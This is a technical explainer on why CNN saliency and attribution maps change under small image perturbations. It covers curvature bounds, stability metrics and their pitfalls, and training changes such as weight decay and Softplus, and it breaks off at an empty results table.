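# Limiting non-linearity when training convolutional networks to stabilise their explanations

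## Why a small change to an image can change a CNN's explanation

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In the 1990s, CNNs did well at reading handwritten digits and finding faces. In 2012, a CNN set a record on the ImageNet benchmark for object recognition, with an error rate of 16.4% against 26.1% for the runner-up, according to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013).

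An explanation map is meant to show why a network gave the scores it did. Also called a saliency map or attribution map, it assigns each pixel a number for how much that pixel mattered to one prediction, and software usually displays it as a heat map over the image. A doctor might use one to see which part of a tissue image led a network to predict "malignant". But two images that look identical to a person and receive the same prediction can have very different maps. Researchers have proposed several remedies, and one family of them limits how sharply the network's output bends as the image changes during training.

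### What a CNN computes

A CNN receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. Each filter produces a new grid of numbers, which becomes input to the next layer. Pooling layers shrink the grids, usually by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. The final layers combine the remaining numbers into one score per class, and the highest-scoring class is the prediction. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) ran their experiments on a small CNN with four convolutional layers using 3 by 3 pixel filters, two pooling layers, and two final layers. It outputs ten scores, one for each class in CIFAR-10,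 a standard collection of small colour images.

After computing its weighted sums, a layer applies an activation function to each number separately. The most common one is ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear function between them, any number of layers would reduce to one linear formula, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. ReLU's slope changes only at zero, so the network is exactly linear across any set of images on which the same neurons are active. Such a set is called a linear region, and the network's slope changes only where the image crosses from one region into the next. Max-pooling adds more borders between regions, at the points where a different number becomes the largest in its neighbourhood. Softplus, log(1 + exp(βx))/β, is a smooth alternative to ReLU that follows it closely when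 β is large and bends more gently when β is small.

### Three ways of calculating an explanation map

The simplest map comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). The paper starts from a class score that is a linear function of the image, S = w·x + b, where the size of each weight in w gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A CNN's score is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. These derivatives form the gradient, written ∇g for a network whose winning score is g, and the map made from it is the Gradient explanation. One backward pass through the network computes it. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

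Gradient×Input multiplies the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel by that pixel's value. In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up to the score, so each product is its pixel's exact contribution.

Both maps can miss a pixel that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet it has already gone flat at x = 1, so the derivative at x = 2 is zero and the input gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black one, and collects the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual image x. The importance of pixel i is

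(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the one-ReLU example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an importance of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the importance values of all the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Programs approximate the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

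### The first demonstrations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested the stability of such maps in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took 512 ImageNet images that a pretrained network classified correctly and compared each image's map before and after a faint perturbation, with a limit on how much any pixel could change. The maps came from the Gradient explanation, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes importance scores back through the layers by comparison with a reference image.

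Even random noise disturbed the maps. When every pixel moved up or down at random by 8 (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255), on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three kinds of map. That figure probably overstates the visible change, since the damage was local and the maps kept their overall shape fairly well. Perturbations designed to disturb the maps changed them far more. In one case, the most important region moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, though the network still classified the picture correctly as a trailer truck. The predicted class never changed in these tests, and the network's confidence hardly did. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb.

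Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) obtained a stronger result two years later in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They showed that a barely visible perturbation could make the map resemble a target they had chosen. In one example, a picture of a dog received the explanation map of a picture of a cat. In another, the map spelled out a sentence saying that it had been manipulated. The scores for all classes, not only the winning one, barely changed, and the median change in the output was on the order of one thousandth. The main experiment tested six explanation methods, including the three described above, on VGG-16, using 100 ImageNet images for each method. Three other architectures gave comparable results for the Gradient explanation, so the problem is not specific to one architecture.

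The map can change a lot while the scores barely change because the two can be most sensitive to different changes in the image. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction in which the map changes fastest with the direction in which the score changes fastest for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and concluded that the two can be at right angles. A step in the first direction can then change the map without changing the score. A network may therefore give very dependable predictions and still have unstable explanations.

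### How fast the gradient can change

The input Hessian, H, describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, and its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the derivative for pixel i changes as pixel j changes. For a very small step δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, the form Ghorbani and colleagues use.

Walk in a straight line from the image x to the perturbed image x + δ, and let t run from 0 to 1 along the way. At each point the gradient is changing at the rate H(x + tδ)δ. Adding up these changes gives

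∇g(x + δ) − ∇g(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ) δ dt.

A matrix can stretch a vector by at most a certain factor, its spectral norm. The integrand is therefore never longer than the largest norm of H along the line multiplied by the length of δ, and the same limit applies to the integral:

‖∇g(x + δ) − ∇g(x)‖ ≤ (largest ‖H‖ along the line) × ‖δ‖.

Dombrowski and colleagues derived the bound in their 2020 paper for a path of any shape, using the path's length instead of ‖δ‖. They measure H by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so their bound also holds, but is somewhat looser. Below, curvature means the size of the input Hessian.

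The 2019 paper derived a related bound from geometry. All the images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at any image on it is perpendicular to the surface. If the gradient changes direction sharply over a short distance along the surface, the surface must be strongly curved there. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that the change in the gradient's direction between two images is at most the greatest curvature of the surface times the length of the shortest route along it from one image to the other. That route can be much longer than the straight line between them. The later argument, which uses the Hessian, has the advantage that the score does not have to stay exactly constant.

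The bound rules out a large change in the gradient when the curvature and the step are both small. High curvature doesn't always produce a large change, because the step may be in a direction in which the network is almost linear. This fits the finding that random noise changed the maps less than perturbations designed to change them.

The bound also applies to the other two maps, with adjustments. For Gradient×Input, the change is the change in the gradient times the new pixel values, plus the old gradient times δ. The second term is small when the perturbation is faint compared with the pixels. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a line from a fixed baseline to the image. When the image moves by δ, points on the line move by half of δ on average, so the bound on the averaged gradient is half as large. This is only an upper limit, however, and the average also depends on curvature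 far from the image. Measurements are consistent with this analysis. Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to CIFAR-10 test images and correlated an ordinary ReLU network's maps before and after, where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 no relation. The average correlation was 0.32 for the Gradient explanation, 0.44 for Gradient×Input and 0.53 for Integrated Gradients.

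The length of δ also matters, and larger images allow a longer δ. If an image consists of n numbers and each can change by up to ε, δ can be as long as ε√n. That is about 55ε for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, and about 388ε for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks. An equally faint perturbation can therefore be seven times as long in the larger image. Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 maps harder to disturb than ImageNet maps and attributed this to the number of dimensions, although the two experiments also used different networks.

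They illustrate the point with a single unit, S = φ(w·x), where φ is a smooth non-linear function. The relative change in a pixel's importance is (w·δ)φ″/φ′, which can grow with the number of pixels. But this expression is the same for every pixel, so the whole map brightens or dims together, and scaling it to a fixed total, as they do in their experiments, removes the change. One pixel can gain importance at the expense of another only if the network has at least two units with different weights.

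### A network with two units

The effect also appears in a network with only two units, f = σ(x1) + σ(x2), where x1 and x2 are the pixels of a two-pixel "image" and σ is the activation function. Pixel values can be negative because it is common to subtract the average image first. Moving from (0.1, −0.1) to (−0.1, 0.1), a step of length 0.283, swaps the two pixel values, so the output is the same at both points whatever σ is.

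With ReLU, only the first unit is active at the start, so the gradient is (1, 0) and all the importance goes to the first pixel. At the end, only the second unit is active, so the gradient is (0, 1). The explanation has turned by 90 degrees, the largest angle possible between two maps without negative entries, yet the output is 0.1 at both the start and the end.

The slope of Softplus, 1/(1 + exp(−βx)), rises gradually from 0 to 1, whereas ReLU's slope jumps. At β = 5, the gradient turns by about 27.5 degrees between the two points, from (0.62, 0.38) to (0.38, 0.62). At β = 1, it turns by about 5.7 degrees, from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525). The second derivative of Softplus reaches its maximum, β/4, at zero. The straight line between the two points passes through (0, 0), so the largest spectral norm of the Hessian along that line is also β/4, which gives the bound.

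| Activation | Turn of the gradient | Length of the change in the gradient | Bound: largest Hessian norm × 0.283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 90° | 1.414 | none (the kink has no finite second derivative) |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 27.5° | 0.346 | 0.354 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 5.7° | 0.071 | 0.071 |

The bound is almost exact for Softplus here because the step is short and passes through the point of greatest curvature. It will rarely be this tight for a deep network.

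The second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist, so a program that computes the Hessian of a ReLU network at an ordinary image will find no curvature. The curvature is concentrated on the borders between linear regions. An example is the path from the first point to the second that keeps the output at 0.1. It goes straight up to (0.1, 0), diagonally to (0, 0.1), and then left to (−0.1, 0.1), a distance of 0.341 instead of 0.283 in a straight line. The gradient is (1, 0) on the first stretch, (1, 1) on the second and (0, 1) on the third, so it turns only at the corners, by 45 degrees each time. Dombrowski and colleagues work through the same function with its axes rotated, and show that the integral still gives the right answer if the second derivative at a kink is treated as an infinitely narrow spike of finite area.

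In this example, softplus spreads the gradient's turn over a longer distance but doesn't remove it. At β = 1, a step five times as long would again turn the gradient by 27.5 degrees. Smoothness therefore protects the map only against small changes to the image, the kind considered here.

### Why constrain the training, and what it might cost

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that an unstable map does not mean the explanation method is broken. The Gradient explanation is supposed to give the network's sensitivity at one particular image, and it does so correctly both before and after the perturbation. The map changes because the sensitivities themselves differ. In the two-unit network with ReLU, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both correct, and any method that returned the same map at both points would be describing a different function.

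If training produces a network with low curvature, its plain gradient varies slowly as the image changes, so the explanation map doesn't need smoothing afterwards. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed the function only when computing the explanation, which means the map belongs to a different function from the one making the predictions. They left changes to training for future work. Ghorbani and colleagues had already suggested that constraining a network's non-linearity during training and coarsening the input values "may be useful", but they tested neither.

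It also follows from the bound that explanations would be perfectly stable if the network had no curvature. A linear network has a Hessian of zero and the same gradient at every image, but it classifies images poorly. Suppose a linear network has to tell cats from dogs, so that its cat score minus its dog score should be positive for a cat and negative for a dog. A photograph of a black cat on a white background and its negative, a white cat on black, average to uniform grey. Because the network is linear, the score difference for the grey image is the average of the differences for the two cats, so it must be positive if both cats are classified correctly. By the same argument, classifying a photograph of a dog and its negative correctly requires the score difference for the grey image to be negative. No choice of weights can therefore get all four pictures right, whereas a network with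 a few ReLU units can do so easily.

A linear network's gradient is stable, but it also gives the same Gradient explanation for every image, which is of little use for understanding what mattered in a particular one. Training therefore has to leave the network some curvature, and experiments are needed to find how much. On their small CIFAR-10 network, Dombrowski and colleagues found that moderate constraints left accuracy about the same, while the strongest ones lowered it.

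## Measuring curvature and explanation stability

To test whether a constraint works, a researcher trains the same network with and without it, keeping the other training settings the same so that any difference comes from the constraint. Both versions are then measured on the same images for accuracy, curvature, and how much their explanation maps change under random noise and under a perturbation designed to disturb them. Most of these can be measured in more than one way, and some common choices give a network a good score even though its maps are no steadier than before.

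### Scoring the similarity of two maps

A Gradient explanation of a colour image has three numbers for each pixel, and each can be positive or negative. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues add up the absolute values of each pixel's three numbers, then normalise the map by dividing it by its total, so that the importance values sum to 1. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so the viewer sees only the relative importance of the pixels.

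| Score | Range | Value for identical maps |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| Top-k overlap | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Relative gradient change | 0 upwards, no limit | 0 |
| Relative Output Stability | 0 upwards, no limit | 0 |
| Angle score, 2 sin(α/2) | 0 to 2 | 0 |

Pearson correlation subtracts each map's average from its values and takes the cosine of the angle between the results. For maps a and b with averages ā and b̄, it is

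Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²).

The average of 0.32 for an ordinary network's Gradient explanation under noise therefore corresponds to an angle of about 71 degrees.

SSIM compares two maps one small window at a time. In each window it combines the similarity of the averages, the similarity of the variances, and the correlation between the values, and the final score is the average over all windows. Its formula also contains two small constants that prevent division by zero, and these have to match the maps' range. If a map of 224 by 224 pixels sums to 1, a typical value is about 0.00002. Constants meant for images with values between 0 and 1 are then far larger than anything in the map, and any two maps score close to 1. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues described both SSIM and Pearson correlation as ranging from 0 to 1, but both can be negative.

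Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important pixels that are still among the top k after the perturbation. For an image with n pixels, two unrelated maps share on average k/n of their top k pixels by chance, which is 2% when k = 1,000 and the image is 224 by 224 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues also used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares the order of all the pixels, including the thousands of unimportant ones.

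Relative gradient change is the length of the change in the gradient divided by the length of the original gradient:

‖∇g(x + δ) − ∇g(x)‖ / ‖∇g(x)‖.

*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) uses this score because it has a simple connection to curvature, given below. The score counts changes in the gradient's length as well as its direction, so if the gradient doubles in length without turning, the score is 1 even though the normalised map is the same. A small score still guarantees a small turn. At 0.1, the gradient can't have turned by more than about 6 degrees.

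The angle score ignores the lengths of the maps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) scales both maps to length 1 and measures the distance between them, which is 2 sin(α/2) for maps at an angle α. The score is 0 for maps that point the same way, about 1.41 for maps at right angles and 2 for opposite maps. Maps made of absolute values can't be more than 90 degrees apart, so their score can't exceed about 1.41.

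Relative Output Stability (ROS) compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, define it, for a map φ and class scores z, as the largest value of

‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, ε_min)

over nearby images x′ with the same predicted class. The division by φ(x) is pixel by pixel, so a pixel with almost no importance can dominate the result. The small number ε_min prevents division by zero when the class scores don't change.

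ROS and SSIM can disagree. On CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains the network on images perturbed to raise its loss, improved the SSIM of the Gradient explanation under noise but worsened its ROS from 2.33 to 2.55. Part of this increase may come from the denominator of ROS, which is the change in the class scores. Adversarial training makes those scores less responsive to small changes in the image, so the same change in the map gives a higher ROS. SSIM more directly measures whether a map stays the same when the image barely changes.

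### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

Random noise tests maps under ordinary disturbances, such as those from a camera sensor. The noise has to be strong enough to affect the maps but too weak to affect the predictions. To find such a level, Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) varied the noise on the CIFAR-10 test images and plotted accuracy and Pearson correlation against ν, the noise's standard deviation as a fraction of the pixel range. Between 0.005 and 0.025, accuracy fell only mildly while the correlation fell a lot, so they used noise levels in that range for their experiments.

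Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, use a more explicit rule. They generate at least 100 perturbed copies of each input, adjust the noise until an average of at least 95% of the copies keep their predicted class, and discard the rest. They used tabular data, but the rule works for images too. When several networks are compared, they should all receive the same noise, set to suit the network whose predictions change most easily.

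Papers differ widely in how much noise they use. At ν = 0.025, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 1.4 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Srinivas and colleagues tested noise with lengths from 0.001 to 0.1. A stability score means little unless it is reported with the length of the perturbation and the scale of the pixels.

A worst-case test looks for the perturbation within a fixed limit that changes the map most. It starts at or near the original image, calculates which small change to the pixels would alter the map fastest, steps in that direction, and repeats. Ghorbani and colleagues took 300 steps and, from the images that kept the original predicted class, chose the one whose map differed most from the original map.

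Keeping the class is a weak condition, since a network's confidence could fall from 99% to 51% without breaking it. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead look for the perturbation, of length at most ε, that maximises

2 sin(α/2) − γ‖l(x) − l(x + δ)‖,

where l is the list of log-probabilities for all classes and γ sets the penalty for changing them. The penalty also lowers the score itself, so scores calculated with different values of γ are not comparable.

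Any search for the worst perturbation may miss it, so the largest change it finds is only a lower limit on how far the map can change. A weak search therefore makes a network look more stable than it is. The bound from the Hessian, by contrast, is an upper limit.

### Two norms of the Hessian, and normalised curvature

The spectral norm of the input Hessian H is its largest absolute eigenvalue, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. For an n-dimensional input, the Frobenius norm can therefore be up to √n times as large as the spectral norm, which is about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

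A small step δ in the input changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian. The Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F corresponds to tests with random noise, because when δ is Gaussian, the typical length of Hδ is ‖H‖_F/√n times the length of δ, where n is the number of input dimensions. The spectral norm corresponds to worst-case tests, because it is the factor in the worst direction. If all the curvature lies in one direction, the two norms are equal, and a worst-case step in a CIFAR-10 image changes the gradient about 55 times as much as a typical random step of the same length, so a noise test can miss the curvature almost completely.

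Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) avoid this by drawing a random vector v whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1. They then differentiate the dot product of v and the gradient with one more backward pass, which gives Hv. The squared length of Hv equals ‖H‖_F² on average. Estimating the spectral norm involves repeatedly multiplying a vector by H and rescaling the result to length 1 until the factor by which H stretches it settles.

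Both norms depend on the scale of the network's output. Multiplying the output by 0.1 multiplies every derivative by 0.1, so the Hessian norm falls tenfold, but the network is no more linear than it was. To correct for this, Srinivas and colleagues divide the spectral norm by the length of the gradient:

normalised curvature = ‖H‖ / (‖∇g‖ + ε).

The constant ε only prevents division by zero. The next table gives the values at the point (0.1, −0.1) for the two-unit network f = σ(x1) + σ(x2), with Softplus at β = 5. The last two rows compare the network's map at that point with its map at (−0.1, 0.1).

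| Measurement | f | 0.1 × f |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.728 | 0.0728 |
| Frobenius norm of the Hessian | 1.66 | 0.166 |
| Spectral norm of the Hessian | 1.18 | 0.118 |
| Normalised curvature (ε = 0) | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Distance between the two maps, not normalised | 0.346 | 0.0346 |
| Angle score | 0.476 | 0.476 |

Both Hessian norms make the scaled network look ten times better, even though its normalised map changes exactly as much as before. ROS errs in the opposite direction because scaling does not affect the relative change in the map but makes the change in the class scores ten times smaller. ROS therefore rises tenfold wherever the change in the scores stays above ε_min.

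The choice of measure can reverse which network appears less curved. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, Srinivas and colleagues compared a network trained with a penalty on its gradient's length with one trained to have low normalised curvature. The network with the gradient penalty had a lower average Hessian norm (777 against 1,144) but a higher average normalised curvature (89 against 70).

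Srinivas and colleagues show that if normalised curvature is at most C everywhere, the relative change in the gradient over a step δ is at most ‖δ‖C × exp(‖δ‖C). The exponential accounts for the gradient possibly growing during the step, since a larger gradient allows a larger Hessian for the same C. For short steps, the limit is close to ‖δ‖C. Their standard CIFAR-100 network had an average normalised curvature of 271, so a step of length 0.001 could change a typical gradient by about 27% of its length.

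### Why a ReLU network can appear to have no curvature

The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero at an ordinary image even if the map jumps nearby, as in the two-unit network. The normalised curvature, which is divided by the length of the gradient, is then zero too. A worst-case search also fails, because it follows the derivative of the map, which is zero, so it never moves and the map gets a perfect score. Noise tests are not affected, because they compare the maps of two images and need no second derivatives. A measured curvature of zero together with maps that change under random noise is therefore a clear sign of this error.

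One remedy is to replace ReLU with Softplus at a high β while measuring. Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) used Softplus to search for perturbations, then tested the resulting images on the original ReLU network. This test is essential because it shows that the effect doesn't come from the replacement. Srinivas and colleagues go further and train their baseline network using Softplus with β = 1,000, which behaves almost like ReLU but has a Hessian everywhere.

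A high β works less well for measuring curvature at single images. At β = 1,000, the second derivative of Softplus is 250 at zero, about 0.05 at a distance of 0.01, and practically zero at 0.1, so the two-unit network would still seem to have no curvature at (0.1, −0.1). In a deep network, a few neurons close to their kinks can determine the result at an image, and the average over many images may be erratic. The standard network's figure of 271 had a spread of 75 across two training runs. A lower β gives steadier numbers, but for a different network, whose map turns more gradually.

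The other remedy is to explain the log-probability instead of the class score. The softmax function that turns class scores into probabilities is smooth and curved, so the log-probability usually has a non-zero second derivative even when every class score is linear. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that this makes a Softplus replacement unnecessary and keeps the test closer to real use.

It solves only part of the problem. Let g₁, g₂ and so on be the gradients of the class scores, p₁, p₂ and so on the probabilities, and ḡ the average of the gradients weighted by the probabilities. Within a linear region, the Hessian of the negative log-probability is

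Σⱼ pⱼ (gⱼ − ḡ)(gⱼ − ḡ)ᵀ.

This matrix measures how much the gradients of the plausible classes differ from one another. It doesn't capture the kinks, and it shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain of one class. Even a network that is linear up to a final softmax has curvature by this measure. A worst-case search based on the matrix can move away from its starting point and may cross kinks, but it isn't guided towards them.

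The search also fails when there are only two classes. The gradient of the predicted class's log-probability is then (1 − p)d, where p is that class's probability and d is the gradient of its score minus the gradient of the other class's score. Inside a linear region d is constant, so a step changes the length of this gradient but not its direction, and the gradient of the angle score is zero. The direction can change within a linear region only if there are three or more classes.

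The two-class case also suggests an explanation for a result that Srinivas and colleagues do not explain. They found that the gradient and Hessian norms of the loss were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while the normalised curvature of their standard network differed by only 2.5%. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class. For two classes and a correct prediction within a linear region, its gradient has norm (1 − p)‖d‖ and its Hessian has norm p(1 − p)‖d‖². Both are tiny when the network is very confident, as it usually is on training images. The ratio of the Hessian norm to the gradient norm is p‖d‖, which hardly depends on confidence once p is close to 1.

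But p‖d‖ depends on the scale of the class scores. Multiplying the scores by 0.1 makes d ten times shorter and lowers p, so the normalised curvature of the loss falls at least tenfold. Scaling leaves normalised curvature unchanged only when it is applied to the function being differentiated. When the curvature is measured on the loss, a network can therefore look flatter merely because its class scores are smaller.

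The two remedies capture different parts of the curvature. The Hessian of the loss is the sum of a softmax term and a term from the curvature of the class scores. In a ReLU network, only the softmax term is visible at an ordinary image. Softplus makes the other term visible too, and Srinivas and colleagues include both by measuring the loss of a Softplus network. For a worst-case test of a ReLU network, the safest approach is to search with a Softplus replacement and score the result on the original network, using the explanation map its users will see.

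### How the measurements go wrong

Comparing maps without normalising them gives better scores to networks with small gradients. In the scaled two-unit network, the distance between the maps fell tenfold, and the mean squared error, another common score, would fall a hundredfold. This problem shows up when either measure improves but the Pearson correlation or the angle score doesn't.

Testing only with random noise can hide most of the instability. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, divided the change in the map by the length of the perturbation and recorded the largest value among 50 perturbed versions of each of 50 images. They chose the perturbations either at random or by searching for images that lowered the predicted class's score. For all seven established explanation methods they tested,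 the search gave a larger average, from about three times to more than a hundred times as large. Its target was the class score, so a search aimed at the maps could find still larger changes. (Two artificial methods that return the same map for every image scored a perfect zero.)

A changed prediction also distorts the result. If noise changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", the new map explains the dog score, so it should look different. Counting such images makes a network with fragile predictions appear to have fragile explanations too. Excluding them raises the average similarity but creates a subtler bias, because a network with fragile predictions loses more of its difficult images. If the networks keep different numbers of images, the comparison may have this bias.

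Bhusal and colleagues reduce the bias by scoring 1,000 images that all the compared networks classify correctly, so the results apply to easier images. One of their networks had an accuracy of 66.6% on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, so at least a third of the test images were ineligible.

Stability means very little without accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, on the same ten classes. The ordinary network had an accuracy of 77% and an average worst-case score of 0.61. Replacing its ReLUs with a smoother function after training lowered the score to 0.00, apparently perfect stability, but accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

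## Smooth activations, weight decay and a Hessian penalty

In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed three changes to training that should lower a network's curvature: weight decay, Softplus activations in place of ReLU, and a penalty on the size of the input Hessian. These changes alter the network itself, unlike their 2019 smoothing method, so any explanation method can benefit. Their paper was published in *Pattern Recognition* in January 2022.

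To test these changes, they trained 145 versions of their small CIFAR-10 network and listed the accuracy and stability of each in an appendix. The results support the paper's main claim that the changes make the maps more stable under random noise. They also show that weight decay contributes less to the combination than the paper suggests.

### An upper bound built from the weights

All three proposals rest on one theorem about fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Write ‖W₁‖ to ‖W_L‖ for the Frobenius norms of the weights in the L layers, s₁ for the steepest slope of the activation function, and s₂ for its largest second derivative. Then

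‖H‖_F ≤ s₂ × Σₘ s₁^(L+m−2) × (‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖)² × (‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖),

where m runs from 1 to L.

The formula comes from differentiating the network twice. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of every layer's weights and activation slopes. Differentiating that product again gives one term for each layer m. In this term, the activation's second derivative replaces its slope at layer m, and the product gains a factor for how fast the input to layer m's activation changes with the pixels. That factor contains the weights of layers 1 to m, so those weights appear twice in the term and the weights of later layers appear once.

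For Softplus, s₁ is 1 and s₂ is β/4. With β = 10 and three layers that each have a norm of 10, s₂ is 2.5 and the three terms are 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. The bound is then 2.5 × 1,110,000, or about 2.8 million. The theorem assumes an activation function after the last layer. Most classifiers have none there, which removes the largest term and lowers the bound to 275,000.

Measured Hessian norms are far smaller than the bound. One trained network, using Softplus with β = 10, had an average weight norm of 11.2 and an average Hessian norm of 92. Six fully connected layers with that weight norm would give a bound of about a trillion, even with no activation after the last one. The comparison is rough, because the network is mostly convolutional and its layers have unequal norms, but the two figures differ by a factor of about ten billion.

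The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case at every step. It assumes that every neuron's input is exactly at the bend of the activation function, where the second derivative is largest. At β = 10, the second derivative falls below 3% of its maximum when the input is only 0.5 away from the bend. The bound also assumes that each layer stretches its input by the full Frobenius norm and that no terms cancel.

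Such a number cannot guarantee a steady map, but the formula does show which quantities to reduce. In the three-layer example, halving β halves the bound, while halving the weight norms makes it 57 times smaller. In real networks, the Hessian norm falls with β roughly as the formula suggests. Without weight decay, it averaged 504 at β = 10, 281 at β = 5 and 59 at β = 1. Reducing the weights has a much smaller effect than the formula suggests. When stronger weight decay halved the average weight norm from 22.9 to 11.2, the Hessian norm fell from 299 to 92, about a factor of three.

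### What the theory gives for ReLU

Softplus turns into ReLU as β grows without limit, and the bound then becomes infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore derived a separate bound for ReLU networks. The gradient's jump at a kink can't be larger than P, the product of all the layers' weight norms. For a path that crosses K kinks and along which the output stays constant, their theorem is

‖∇g(x + δ) − ∇g(x)‖² ≤ K × P².

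From this they conclude that weight decay "certifiably improves robustness" for ReLU networks as well, because it makes P smaller.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the gradient of a fully connected ReLU network is never longer than P. Any two gradients therefore differ by at most 2P, and the squared difference is at most 4P² whatever the path. The theorem improves on this only for paths that cross fewer than four kinks. The CIFAR-10 network has nearly 100,000 neurons with an activation function, and noise over a whole image will usually push far more than four of them across their kinks.

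Shrinking all the weights of a ReLU network by the same factor, and adjusting the biases to match, shrinks its scores but leaves its normalised explanation map unchanged. A smaller P therefore does not guarantee that the rescaled heat map a viewer sees is more stable, and the claim that smaller weight norms lead to stable maps depends on experiments.

### Weight decay

Weight decay changes the rule by which training updates each weight w:

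w ← w − α(∂L₀/∂w + λw).

Here L₀ is the ordinary training loss, α is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Besides taking the usual gradient step, each update multiplies the weight by 1 − αλ, so weights shrink towards zero if they do little to lower the loss. This adds almost no computation to training. Practitioners had long used the rule to improve accuracy on new images, but its effect on explanation maps was a new finding.

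Dombrowski and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five values of λ. The Pearson correlations below are between Gradient explanations before and after adding Gaussian noise of level ν.

| λ | Accuracy | Correlation at ν = 0.005 | Correlation at ν = 0.025 | Average weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.75% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 30.8 |
| 0.00005 | 86.38% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 23.3 |
| 0.0005 | 88.63% | 0.84 | 0.45 | 11.4 |
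| 0.005 | 86.10% | 0.89 | 0.62 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 81.41% | 0.89 | 0.64 | 3.6 |

Every value of λ from 0.00005 to 0.005 gave steadier maps and slightly higher accuracy than no decay. The network trained with λ = 0.005 was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate network in the table, though its correlation was higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.45. Raising λ to 0.01 barely changed the correlation, but accuracy fell by almost five more points because the decay kept the weights too small to separate the classes.

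### Training with Softplus

The bound is proportional to β only if the weights stay the same size, and training could cancel the effect of a smaller β by enlarging them. Softplus with β = 10 gives the same output at x as one tenth of Softplus with β = 1 at 10x. Multiplying the first layer's weights and all the hidden layers' biases by 10, and dividing the last layer's weights by 10, therefore converts a network with β = 10 into one with β = 1 that computes the same function and has the same curvature at every image. A small β alone doesn't limit which functions the network can compute, so it doesn't guarantee stability.

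Dombrowski and colleagues found that training does not appear to produce such compensating weights. Without weight decay, the average weight norm stayed between 27.8 and 30.0 for all four values of β they tried. In the networks whose layers they compared, the largest weights were always in the fifth layer, the first of the two fully connected ones. Artificially changing β moved the maximum to a different layer. Training from scratch with a smaller β thus leads to a different, less curved function, although this is not mathematically guaranteed.

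With λ = 0.0005, the results were as follows.

| Activation | Accuracy | Correlation at ν = 0.025 | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
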